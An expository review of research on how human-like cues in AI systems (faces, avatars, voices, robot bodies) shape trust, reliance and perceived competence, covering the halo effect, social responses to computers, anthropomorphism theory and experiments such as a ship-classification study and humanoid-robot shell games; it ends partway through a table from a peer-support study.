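# How human-like faces, voices and bodies affect trust in the competence of AI systems

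## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

Many AI systems have human features, such as a face on a screen, a spoken voice, a first name, or sometimes a body with a head and arms. People judge how capable a machine is partly from these features, although they are weak evidence of how often it is right. Research on the gap between how capable a machine seems and how capable it is draws on two older fields, the study of trust in automation (autopilots, ship navigation, factory controllers) and of how people respond to robots.

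A small firm might have two computers running the same software, which reads each receipt and advises whether the firm may deduct the expense from its taxes. One computer shows the advice as a line of text, while the other also shows a woman's face that blinks and reads the line aloud. Both make the same mistakes on the same kinds of receipt. At the end of the day, a bookkeeper has an hour left and must decide whether to check either computer's pile by hand. If she checks only the pile from the computer without a face, the face has influenced her decision even though it has no bearing on the accuracy of the advice.

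### Trust and reliance

The dominant definition of trust in this research comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a machine's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, attitudes lead to intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. For example, a bookkeeper believes that a piece of software reads dates well, feels confident in it, intends to leave that task to it, and then does so.

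People do not always rely on the systems they trust, or trust the systems they rely on. An operator may leave a trusted system off because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves, and someone with a deadline may rely on a system she distrusts. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI systems shallow and weak at mathematics but still relied on them heavily.

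People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its crew relied on a faulty automated navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the machine's reliability. Overtrust is trusting or relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Lee and See use "overtrust" only for the attitude and call the resulting behaviour "misuse"; much of the later literature calls it "overreliance". In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an act, such as a programmer accepting insecure code from a language model, regardless of how the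 programmer feels about the model.

Trust that is calibrated on average can still be misplaced on particular tasks. Lee and See also describe specificity, which is high when trust follows the capability of a particular function at a particular moment. A bookkeeper with specific trust accepts the system's work on printed receipts but checks its work on handwritten ones. Much of what follows concerns whether a face or a voice helps people make such distinctions or just leads them to accept more of everything.

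### The cue and the attribution

A human-like cue is a feature of a machine, such as a blinking face. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities, such as intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) use the word in roughly this sense in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. Other researchers use it for building human-like features into a machine, including Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. The distinction matters because a human-like cue does not always lead people to attribute human qualities to the machine, as the 2023 paper's experiment shows.

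Carter and colleagues had 98 undergraduates classify ships through a simulated periscope, with advice from a system named SAM. Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot, in a picture that a separate panel had picked most often, out of ten, as competent and trustworthy. The rest saw a bare camera lens. The two groups later rated SAM as about equally human-like, with an average of 1.46 for the robot and 1.56 for the lens. When the researchers showed both pictures to 17 other people, the robot scored far higher, at 16.1 against 9.9 (these figures are totals over five questions). People with nothing to compare a machine with may not notice a cue that seems obvious to its designer. Every student also heard SAM speak in a man's voice, so even the lens version had a human-like cue.

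Human-like cues can come from a system's embodiment, meaning the physical or displayed body through which it acts or speaks, or from a voice alone. A physical robot shares the room with people and can hand over a cup or block a doorway. An avatar, a figure or face that represents the system on a screen or in virtual reality, can look and gesture but cannot touch anything. A voice needs no body and works over a telephone. Cues in one channel can also lead people to expect abilities in another. Bartneck and colleagues warn that a naive user who sees a human-shaped face will expect the robot to listen and talk. Results from one channel are at best tentative evidence about the others.

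### Asking people

If a bookkeeper's software has a human-like face, a questionnaire can show whether the face makes her rate the software more highly. Finding out whether she checks fewer receipts requires a record of what she does, and that record must separate right advice from wrong to show whether she lets more mistakes through.

The best-known questionnaires about robots are the Godspeed scales. Bartneck and colleagues assembled them in 2009 because robot developers kept writing their own untested questionnaires, whose results nobody could compare. Each item is a pair of words, and the person rates the robot on a five-point scale between them.

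| Godspeed scale | Word pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike |
| Animacy | 6 | dead/alive, inert/interactive |
| Likeability | 5 | unfriendly/friendly, awful/nice |
| Perceived intelligence | 5 | incompetent/competent, foolish/sensible |
| Perceived safety | 3 | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm |

The perceived-intelligence scale comes closest to measuring judgements of competence. A high score could reflect either what the robot did or the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the judgement of unrelated ones.

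The scales have known weaknesses. One word pair, artificial/lifelike, appears in both the anthropomorphism and animacy scales, so those two scores partly measure the same thing. Bartneck and colleagues present the scores as a way to compare robots and warn against reading them as absolute values. The items within each scale are statistically consistent with one another, but the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, gives the series only 23% on a quality checklist. Among other gaps, it notes that no statistical test has checked whether the items fall into five groups.

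None of the 24 pairs is about trust. Researchers measure that with other questionnaires, such as the twelve statements reprinted in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which include "I am wary" and "I can trust the system". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews a validation of two trust scales, one with twelve items and one with three. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the shorter scale predicted people's intention to rely on the system. Intending to rely on a system is different from actually relying on it, and the review concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

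Trust ratings track behaviour somewhat. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, or about 18% of the variation in following. Carter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between trust ratings and how well people told SAM's good advice from its bad. The kind of trust also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants reversed their decision after talking to each version of a chatbot, and only trust in its competence predicted whether they relied on it.

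### Watching what they do

Bartneck and colleagues themselves call observation of behaviour the more reliable method. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person's final decision matches the machine's. The switch fraction is the share in which the person changes a first answer after seeing the advice. When a machine acts instead of advising, researchers can record whether and how soon the person steps in. In evacuation experiments, they can record whether the person follows the robot. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, catalogue another group of measures, based on signals from the body.

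Behaviour also needs interpreting. Two people may follow the same advice, one out of confidence and the other because they have no better idea, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that their choices look identical. A person may also agree with the advice without being influenced by it, if they would have given the same answer alone. Most experimenters therefore collect an answer before showing the advice, as happened in 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody records one before seeing the machine's advice.

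The bigger problem is that both fractions count right and wrong advice together. Two other rates separate them. **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and **under-reliance** is the share of right advice that a person rejects.

Suppose the receipt software gives yes-or-no advice on whether each of 100 expenses is deductible, and 70 of its answers are right. Two bookkeepers, Ruth and Omar, use it separately. Afterwards both rate their trust in it at 5.5 out of 7.

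| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 63 | 49 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 7 | 21 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 23% | 70% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 58 |

With yes-or-no questions, a decision is correct when the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Ruth therefore makes 63 + 23 = 86 correct decisions, and Omar makes 49 + 9 = 58. The software alone would have scored 70, so Ruth improves on its advice, while Omar does worse than if he had always followed it.

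The trust ratings don't show this at all, and neither does the agreement fraction, because each person followed exactly 70 pieces of advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much accuracy can vary at the same agreement fraction. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

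*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. Omar shows neither of these signs. He accepts 70% of the advice from a system that is 70% accurate, and he accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. He looks perfectly calibrated on average, even though he can't tell right advice from wrong.

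Carter and colleagues measured that ability with d-prime, a statistic from signal detection theory. It is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, after both are converted into standard-deviation units. Ruth's d-prime is about 2.0, and Omar's is zero.

Published over-reliance rates can have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting only cases in which a person started with the correct answer and gave it up for wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts in a similar way and reports that wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. Ruth's 23% includes cases in which she would have made the same mistake by herself, so the teams' lower rate doesn't show that they were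 many times more careful than she was.

### When a cue raises acceptance across the board

If adding a face to the software raises people's acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by ten percentage points, over-reliance rises by ten points. The effect on the number of correct decisions depends on how often the software is right and how often users who reject wrong advice find the correct answer. In a yes-or-no task they always do, because only one other answer is left. With more options, they may reject one wrong answer and choose another.

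Write *p* for the share of advice that is right, *q* for the share of rejected wrong advice that the user puts right, and *d* for the rise in acceptance. The change in accuracy is *d* × [*p* − (1 − *p*) × *q*]. For 100 pieces of advice and a rise of ten points:

| Advice that is right | User corrects rejected errors | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
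| 70 | always | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| 50 | always | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | always | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 40 | two times in three | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | one time in three | 4 | 2 | +2 |

So the same face can raise the final score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and in every row people follow more wrong advice than before. Researchers who report only accuracy could count the top row as a success for the face.

A laboratory experiment found something close to the top row, though with a cue that was not human-like. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system. Half of the participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not those two conclusions matched,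 so a match did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the two conclusions still made people more willing to accept the advice. They followed right advice 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%, and over-reliance rose from 58.1% to 64.2%.

Accuracy rose by about two points, too small a gain to distinguish reliably from chance in this experiment. That it rose rather than fell depended a good deal on how often the system was right. If the system had been right only half the time and people had shifted in the same way, their accuracy would have dropped by about half a point.

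## How a human-like cue becomes a judgement of competence

A blinking face on a computer could make a bookkeeper think the software is more capable, even though the face is no evidence of how well it reads receipts. Psychologists have proposed at least four ways this could happen. She may like the face and think better of everything that comes with it. She may, without thinking, treat the machine by the same social rules she applies to people. She may come to believe that something inside it understands receipts. Or she may assume that because it has a face, it can do what people can do. These explanations are based mostly on how people judge each other, and they lead to different predictions about when a face will matter.

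### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists often sort impressions of other people along two dimensions, competence and warmth. Competence is perceived ability, such as skill or intelligence. Warmth is perceived intent, such as whether somebody seems friendly and well-meaning. *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) explains that people tend to judge warmth first, because they need to know whether a stranger means to help or harm them before they consider how capable the stranger is of doing so. A single lie can ruin an impression of warmth, while impressions of competence respond more to successes, because competence is harder to fake.

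Many of the human-like cues that designers add to machines, such as nodding or eye contact, are ones that people read as warmth in each other, but the bookkeeper needs to know whether the machine is competent. Each of the four proposals describes how she could get from such a cue to a belief about the machine's ability.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. Eight judges also rated the men's general ability as officers and their flying, a highly specialised skill, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.67. Thorndike thought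 such correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. The judges seemed to have formed one general opinion of each cadet and let it influence every score.

Correlations cannot prove this, because good qualities may really go together. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore ran an experiment with the same person in both conditions. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act friendly and respectful towards his students, and half saw him act cold, for example by explaining that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm version scored 5.48 and the cold version 3.18.

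Most students who saw the warm version also found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group was evenly split on his accent, but nearly everyone in the second found it irritating. To check that he hadn't smiled more when playing the warm part, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms about the same in both.

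Most students denied that liking or disliking him had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less. If people are this unaware of the effect, we cannot establish whether the face has influenced the bookkeeper just by asking her.

*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* asked participants how good a teacher a lecturer was, which Nisbett and Wilson had not asked in their study. The experimenters first told some participants that he was a warm person and others that he was cold. Those who expected a warm person judged him the more effective teacher. It made no difference whether the experimenters introduced him as a professor of physical education or of social psychology.

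Good looks can have a similar effect to warmth. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 raters judge the original and filtered versions, with no rater seeing the same person twice. The filter typically raised attractiveness by one point on a seven-point scale, and it also made people seem more intelligent and more trustworthy. The link with intelligence weakened as faces became more attractive, with each extra point of attractiveness going with 0.30 points of perceived intelligence among the original photographs and 0.12 among the filtered ones. If avatars work like photographs, making an already attractive one more attractive would do little to make it seem more intelligent.

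People who see only a photograph have to guess at intelligence, so the halo effect would matter more for machines if it persisted when people could also see the work. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall in which sixty male students graded an essay, some of them with a photograph of its supposed author, a woman, attached. On a nine-point scale, a good essay scored 6.7 with an attractive photograph and 6.6 with none, while a poor essay scored 5.2 and 4.7. With only sixty students split among several groups, the half-point difference could be chance. If the pattern is real and extends to machines, an attractive face would improve people's opinion of a machine's work most when the machine is wrong.

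If the halo effect explains how a face affects a machine's perceived competence, the effect should depend on how much people like the machine's appearance, not on how human it looks. An attractive metal case should work as well as an attractive face, and a human-like face that people find creepy should make the software seem less competent. An attractive face should also raise ratings of qualities unrelated to it, such as battery life.

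### Social rules applied to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people, and often found the same result. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, argued that the human brain has not evolved quickly enough to deal with modern media. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so people respond to a talking machine with the habits they use on each other, even though they know it is a machine. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call these responses mindless because people apply a social rule without considering whether it fits.

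One of the experiments comes close to measuring a judgement of competence. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchange views on each item with a computer, and rank them again. The program gave every student the same information and calculated its ranking from the student's own, so that it disagreed with everyone equally. The researchers told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. They also told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with a "blue computer".

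The team name had no detectable effect, but the shared evaluation had a large one. Students who expected it rated the computer's information as more relevant, helpful and insightful than the others did, although the information was identical. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The experiment therefore found a change in behaviour as well as in stated opinions, without using a face or voice. However, a shared evaluation also gives students a practical reason to cooperate, so it is hard to say how much of the change was social habit. Nass and colleagues measured how far students moved towards the computer's ranking but did not report whether the new rankings were any better.

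People can also apply a social rule, such as a gender stereotype, to a human-like cue and infer ability from it without first liking the system. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes a 1997 experiment in which Nass and colleagues gave computers a male or a female voice. People thought the female-voiced computer knew more about love and relationships and the male-voiced one knew more about technical subjects. Unlike a halo effect, which would have raised or lowered both ratings, the stereotype raised one and lowered the other.

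Lombard and Xu consider some cues strong enough to prompt social responses on their own: a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human-like or animal-like shape. They class size, movement and choice of words as weaker. On this account, a plain avatar that makes eye contact with the user should prompt a stronger social response than a beautiful picture that doesn't.

Reeves and Nass also claimed that these responses occur in everyone and do not fade with experience. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating one of the original studies, in which a computer taught students some facts, quizzed them, and then praised its own teaching. In the 1994 study, students who rated the computer's performance on that same machine rated it higher than students who used another machine in the next room (5.6 against 4.5 on a combined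 index). People are similarly more polite about a colleague to his face. That study had ten students in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. Alternatively, Heyselaar suggests, people today may assume that all computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both machines. Either way, the computer had no face or voice, so the failed replication is little evidence about avatars, but it does weaken the claim that experience makes no difference. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision, in which people who spend years with chatbots build up separate habits for dealing with machines and apply those just as automatically.

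### Seeing a mind in the machine

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory in which any of three conditions can make people more likely to attribute human qualities to things.

- **Knowledge about people comes readily to mind.** Everybody knows from the inside what being a person is like, and hardly anybody knows as much about software. People therefore start from what they know about people and correct it as they learn about the machine. A human-like cue brings that knowledge to mind sooner.
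- **The need to explain and predict.** Suppose the receipt software rejects a restaurant bill of a kind that it accepted last week. The bookkeeper has to guess what it will do next, and "it has become suspicious of lunches" is at least an explanation.
- **The wish for contact.** A lonely person has more reason than others to find company in a machine.

The theory doesn't explain how seeing a mind in software leads people to judge it competent. People also see minds in dogs and babies, but don't consider them competent to give tax advice. A perceived mind should raise perceived competence only when people think it understands the task. For example, if the bookkeeper believes that the software understands what a business lunch is, she may expect it to notice a child's birthday cake on the bill, even if its developers never prepared it for one.

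If a face works this way, its effect should vary considerably between people and occasions. It should be larger for a new user than for the engineer who built the system, and larger when the system behaves unpredictably. In Reeves and Nass's view, it should also depend on attention, because anthropomorphism is a conscious belief that takes effort and tends to lapse when people are tired or busy. They thought social responses, by contrast, were automatic. Lombard and Xu don't accept such a sharp division and treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary mechanisms.

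### Expecting human abilities from a human shape

The simplest proposal is that people expect things that look alike to work alike. It doesn't assume that they like the machine, respond to it out of social habit or believe it has a mind. They expect a robot's hand to grip, and Bartneck and colleagues warned that a human-shaped face with ears leads them to expect that the robot can hear. This reasoning is sound for animals, because a creature with ears generally can hear, but not for machines, because a designer can add ears that aren't connected to anything.

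Expectations formed this way should be specific. A human shape should make people expect speech, dexterity and common sense, but it should not raise their expectations of abilities in which people are weak, such as multiplying long numbers. It could even lower them. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the "machine heuristic", some people's tendency to consider automated systems safer and more trustworthy than humans. For these people, a human face on a calculator would remove a reason to trust its sums.

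Steain and colleagues cite a related idea from other researchers, that people judge human-like robots mainly by their warmth and machine-like robots mainly by their competence, because the two appearances bring different mental models to mind. The robot's job matters too, with warmth counting for more in a sales assistant and competence in a security guard. On this view, a human shape would make people pay less attention to a robot's competence, without necessarily making it seem more competent.

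Steain and colleagues' own experiment gives this idea little support. They had 72 people play a shell game, in which players track a hidden object as cups change places, with two small humanoid robots offering advice. The researchers varied how warm and how competent the robots were, and warmth had no effect. The robots looked human-like, but the game had a score to maximise, so the task may have influenced players more than the robots' appearance did.

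### Robots whose performance is in view

Most of these proposals concern people who have little information beyond the human-like cue. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) varied human-likeness and performance separately, so that viewers could see both. They used online videos, each about a minute long, of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest.

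In the first study, 155 people watched the robot play four rounds of a shell game against a person. The robot guessed right either three times or once. With three shells, one right guess in four is about what chance would produce. In the human-like version, the robot had a name, spoke its answers, pointed to the shell and turned its head. In the other version, it had no name, kept still and showed its answers on the tablet.

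| Viewers' average rating | Three of four right | One of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1–7) | 4.18 | 2.90 |
| Anticipated trust (1–7) | 3.03 | 2.10 |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.70 |

Good performance raised all three ratings. The name, voice and gestures had no detectable effect on either measure of trust. Christoforakos and colleagues had expected these cues to strengthen the effect of good performance, but they did not. With about forty people in each of the four groups, the study could have missed a small effect.

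The human-like version did seem more competent, averaging 3.79 against 3.35 for the silent one, although the two had identical scores in the game. This difference is about a third of the one that performance produced. Christoforakos and colleagues found it in an unplanned exploratory analysis, and it was only just statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a human-like cue can raise perceived competence without raising trust, even when people can see how well the system performs.

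The lack of an effect on trust should be interpreted cautiously, because both versions used the same humanoid robot, with the same head, arms and torso, and differed in whether it talked. Viewers rated the talking version as modestly more human-like, with an average of 2.56 against 1.94 for the silent one on a five-point question (a single item, whereas the Godspeed scales use several). Comparing a humanoid with a plain box might have produced a different result.

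Viewers' own impressions complicate the result. The more human-like a person found the robot, the less that person's rating of its trustworthiness depended on how competent it seemed. This dependence fell by roughly half from the bottom of the human-likeness scale to the top. That would fit the idea that a human shape draws attention away from performance. But the pattern comes from self-reports, it barely reached significance, and a viewer's general good opinion of the robot could have influenced all three ratings, as with Thorndike's judges.

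In the second study, 157 other people watched videos of the robot advising a player in the shell game. The warm robot sympathised after a loss, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The cold robot belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when the player lost. Viewers reported more anticipated trust in the warm robot (3.40 against 2.90) and rated it as much more trustworthy (3.37 against 2.22). Name, voice and gesture again had no detectable effect on trust. The videos made it look as if the robot always knew the answer, so that only its intentions would differ. But the warm robot's advice was right and the cold robot's was wrong, so viewers may have rated the cold robot lower partly because of its bad advice, and not only because of its apparent intentions.

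Nobody in either study had to act on what the robot said, so the results cover only ratings. The game also made performance unusually easy to see, because each round ended with a lifted shell and the tablet showed the final score. By contrast, a bookkeeper who gets advice from software on a hundred receipts may never learn which advice was wrong.

### Telling the routes apart

An experimenter can test which of the four processes is at work by measuring what happens between the cue and the judgement, and then letting people watch the machine perform.

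| Route | What carries the effect | After people have seen the machine perform |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Liking | Remains, perhaps most of all for poor work |
| Social response | Habits from dealing with people | Remains, even in people who know better |
| Mind attribution | Belief that the machine understands | Fades as people learn how the machine works |
| Analogy | Expected abilities | Fades for abilities they have seen tested, remains for others |

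Comparing a likeable machine that looks nothing like a person with a human-like one that people dislike would separate the effect of liking from other effects of human likeness. Giving people a second task at the same time would show whether judging competence from human-like cues takes thought. Asking about particular abilities, some human and some not, would show whether these cues raise expectations of every ability or only of those the body suggests.

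In Christoforakos and colleagues' study of warmth, the robot's name, voice and gestures did not reliably make it seem warmer. This counts a little against the idea that human-like cues make a robot seem competent by making people like it. In their study of competence, people who were generally inclined to see intentions in machines, such as suspecting a computer of running slowly on purpose after being shouted at, rated the robot as somewhat more competent (a correlation of 0.29). This would be expected if human-like cues worked by making the robot seem to have a mind, but the correlation in the warmth study was only 0.15, which could be chance. The researchers did not ask viewers what else they thought the robot could do. Four rounds of a shell game leave nearly all of a robot's abilities untested, and people would still judge those mainly by its human shape.

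## Faces and avatars on screens

A face is one of the easiest human-like cues to add to software, since a designer only has to put a picture beside the text. Researchers have compared systems with and without faces since the 1990s, and on average they have found small differences. Carter and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a human-like face slightly improved both people's reported attitudes, such as liking and trust, and their behaviour, such as how well they performed a task. It explained about 2% of the variation in each. With an effect of that size, a random person who had seen a face would give a higher trust rating than a random person who hadn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if faces had no effect.

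More realistic faces raised ratings a little further but didn't change behaviour. Yee and colleagues were wary even of the small effects, because participants may behave as they think the experimenters want. A participant who notices that a researcher has added a face can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Later experiments had mixed results. Carter and colleagues describe one in which young participants trusted and relied on a medical phone app more when it showed a photograph of a young woman doctor, but older participants did not. In another, people operating an industrial robot found its face distracting and trusted the robot less. Players of an investment game saw partners with six levels of facial realism and preferred the realistic ones, but entrusted the same amount of money to all of them. Carter and colleagues conclude that human-like features affect trust inconsistently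 and often only slightly, and that the effect shows up more in what people say than in what they do.

### Why a picture can't show when a machine is wrong

Carter and colleagues explain these weak results with their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM). They define trust more narrowly than Lee and See do, as a person's confidence that she can predict when the machine will fail. She starts with some expectation and adjusts it as she watches what the machine does. Correct predictions make her more confident, and surprises make her less so. Trust in a machine that is nearly always right can therefore be easily lost if its few errors come without warning, while a machine that is often wrong can be easy to work with if the user knows when to ignore it.

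According to the model, a human-like cue can improve trust calibration only if it helps the user predict errors. A picture of a face doesn't help the bookkeeper decide which receipts to check, because her software shows the same face beside a printed receipt that it has read correctly and a crumpled one that it has misread. The model predicts that any increase in a newcomer's expectations due to a face will wear off as she sees the machine make mistakes.

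The ship experiment tested this by showing each student 96 ships through the simulated periscope. For each ship, the advice system SAM gave a class (warship or merchant) and one of eight headings. The student could accept the advice, or reject it and enter both answers by hand. Students learned immediately whether their final answer was right. To motivate them, the researchers promised to rank them against earlier participants.

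SAM was right about exactly half of the ships, and its errors followed a pattern. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was also right about two-thirds of near ships and one-third of distant ones. These figures imply that in haze it was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. A student who accepted its advice only in clear weather and on near ships in haze would have accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one. The researchers did not reveal this rule, but they told everyone that SAM performed poorly in haze and very poorly in fog, especially at long range.

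The researchers showed SAM as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens and gave it one of three ways of speaking. One version spoke in a monotone. Another raised or lowered its pitch at random, which made it sound more like a person but conveyed no information. The third used a falling pitch for correct answers and a rising pitch, as in a question, for whichever part of the advice was wrong. Students who heard this version practised telling the two pitches apart beforehand.

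Each student had one of the two pictures and one of the three voices, so every student appears twice in this table, under a picture and under a voice. The table covers 93 students because the researchers excluded five who failed attention checks or took too long.

| Version of SAM | Rated trust | Telling right advice from wrong (d-prime) | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 4.93 | 3.06 | 5.36 |
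| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 | 5.17 |
| Monotone voice | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random pitch | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Informative pitch | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The picture made little or no difference, but the informative voice made a very large one. For a student who is as likely to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice, a d-prime of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, and a d-prime of 4.54 means accepting about 99% and 1%. The students who heard the informative voice also got better at using the advice from the first sixteen ships to the last sixteen, while the others showed no clear improvement.

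The scores for the monotone and the random pitch are about what students would get by relying on the weather alone. A student who accepted all advice in clear weather, rejected all of it in fog and tossed a coin in haze would have a d-prime of 1.9. Most of these students seem not to have learned how much distance mattered in haze, even with feedback on every ship.

Carter and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For rated trust, the data were 4.4 times as likely if the robot picture had no effect as if it had one, and for d-prime they were 3.7 times as likely. Both are moderate evidence of no effect. For confidence, the Bayes factor was only 1.7, which is hardly any evidence, so the picture could still have had a small effect on confidence.

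### How far the ship experiment reaches

An unchanging picture can't improve calibration, almost as a matter of logic. It could still do harm, and the experiment is less reassuring about this than it looks, because a face that made people more willing to accept all advice would lead them to follow more wrong advice while leaving d-prime roughly unchanged. The equal trust ratings are only weak evidence against such an effect.

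The students also had a warning about SAM's weaknesses, some practice, and then 96 rounds of immediate feedback on a system that was wrong half the time. HATEM predicts that appearance matters least under those conditions.

Carter and colleagues modelled the supposedly neutral version, a camera lens, on HAL 9000, the murderous talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The experiment may therefore have compared two characters, one with a face and one without. The students also rated the two pictures as about equally human-like, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see one version as much more human than the other.

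The informative voice had an advantage that no real system has, because the experimenters knew every error in advance and made the voice rise for each one. If a system could detect its own mistakes that well, its developer could simply have it withhold the wrong answers. The 4.54 is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a signal of uncertainty could achieve. This result depended on the information in the voice, since the random pitch sounded more human than the monotone but students who heard it used SAM's advice no better.

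HATEM does not rule out that a face can be useful. Carter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a semi-automated car displayed a cartoon figure that shrugged when the car was uncertain. People who saw the figure reported more trust, matched their reliance better to the car's performance and responded faster. A warning light might have worked as well, but people can understand a shrug without a manual. The bookkeeper would benefit from an avatar that frowned at faded receipts, provided that the frown tracked the errors.

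Even an unchanging face might help in an office with several AI systems. In a 2024 conference abstract, *The impact of embodiment on trust calibration and performance*, Krüger describes "system-wide trust", in which people trust all the automated members of a team equally, whatever their individual abilities. Krüger suggests that people might calibrate their trust better if they saw the systems as individuals. A bookkeeper with two programs, one good at restaurant bills and the other poor, might find it easier to remember which is which if they had different faces. The faces would help her choose between the programs, but wouldn't help her tell one program's good answers from its bad ones.

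### Language models with faces

SAM's face was a still picture, and SAM could say only a few words. Developers can now connect a language model to an animated figure that talks, looks at the user and changes its expression. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared such figures with voices alone. Ten people with psychological training each played a distressed first-year university student and had four conversations of five to seven minutes with an AI system playing a supportive fellow student. The system appeared as a virtual human in two conversations and was only a voice in the other two. Within each pair, one system was a general-purpose language model and the other used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy.

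| Average rating (0–10) | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed the person's concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

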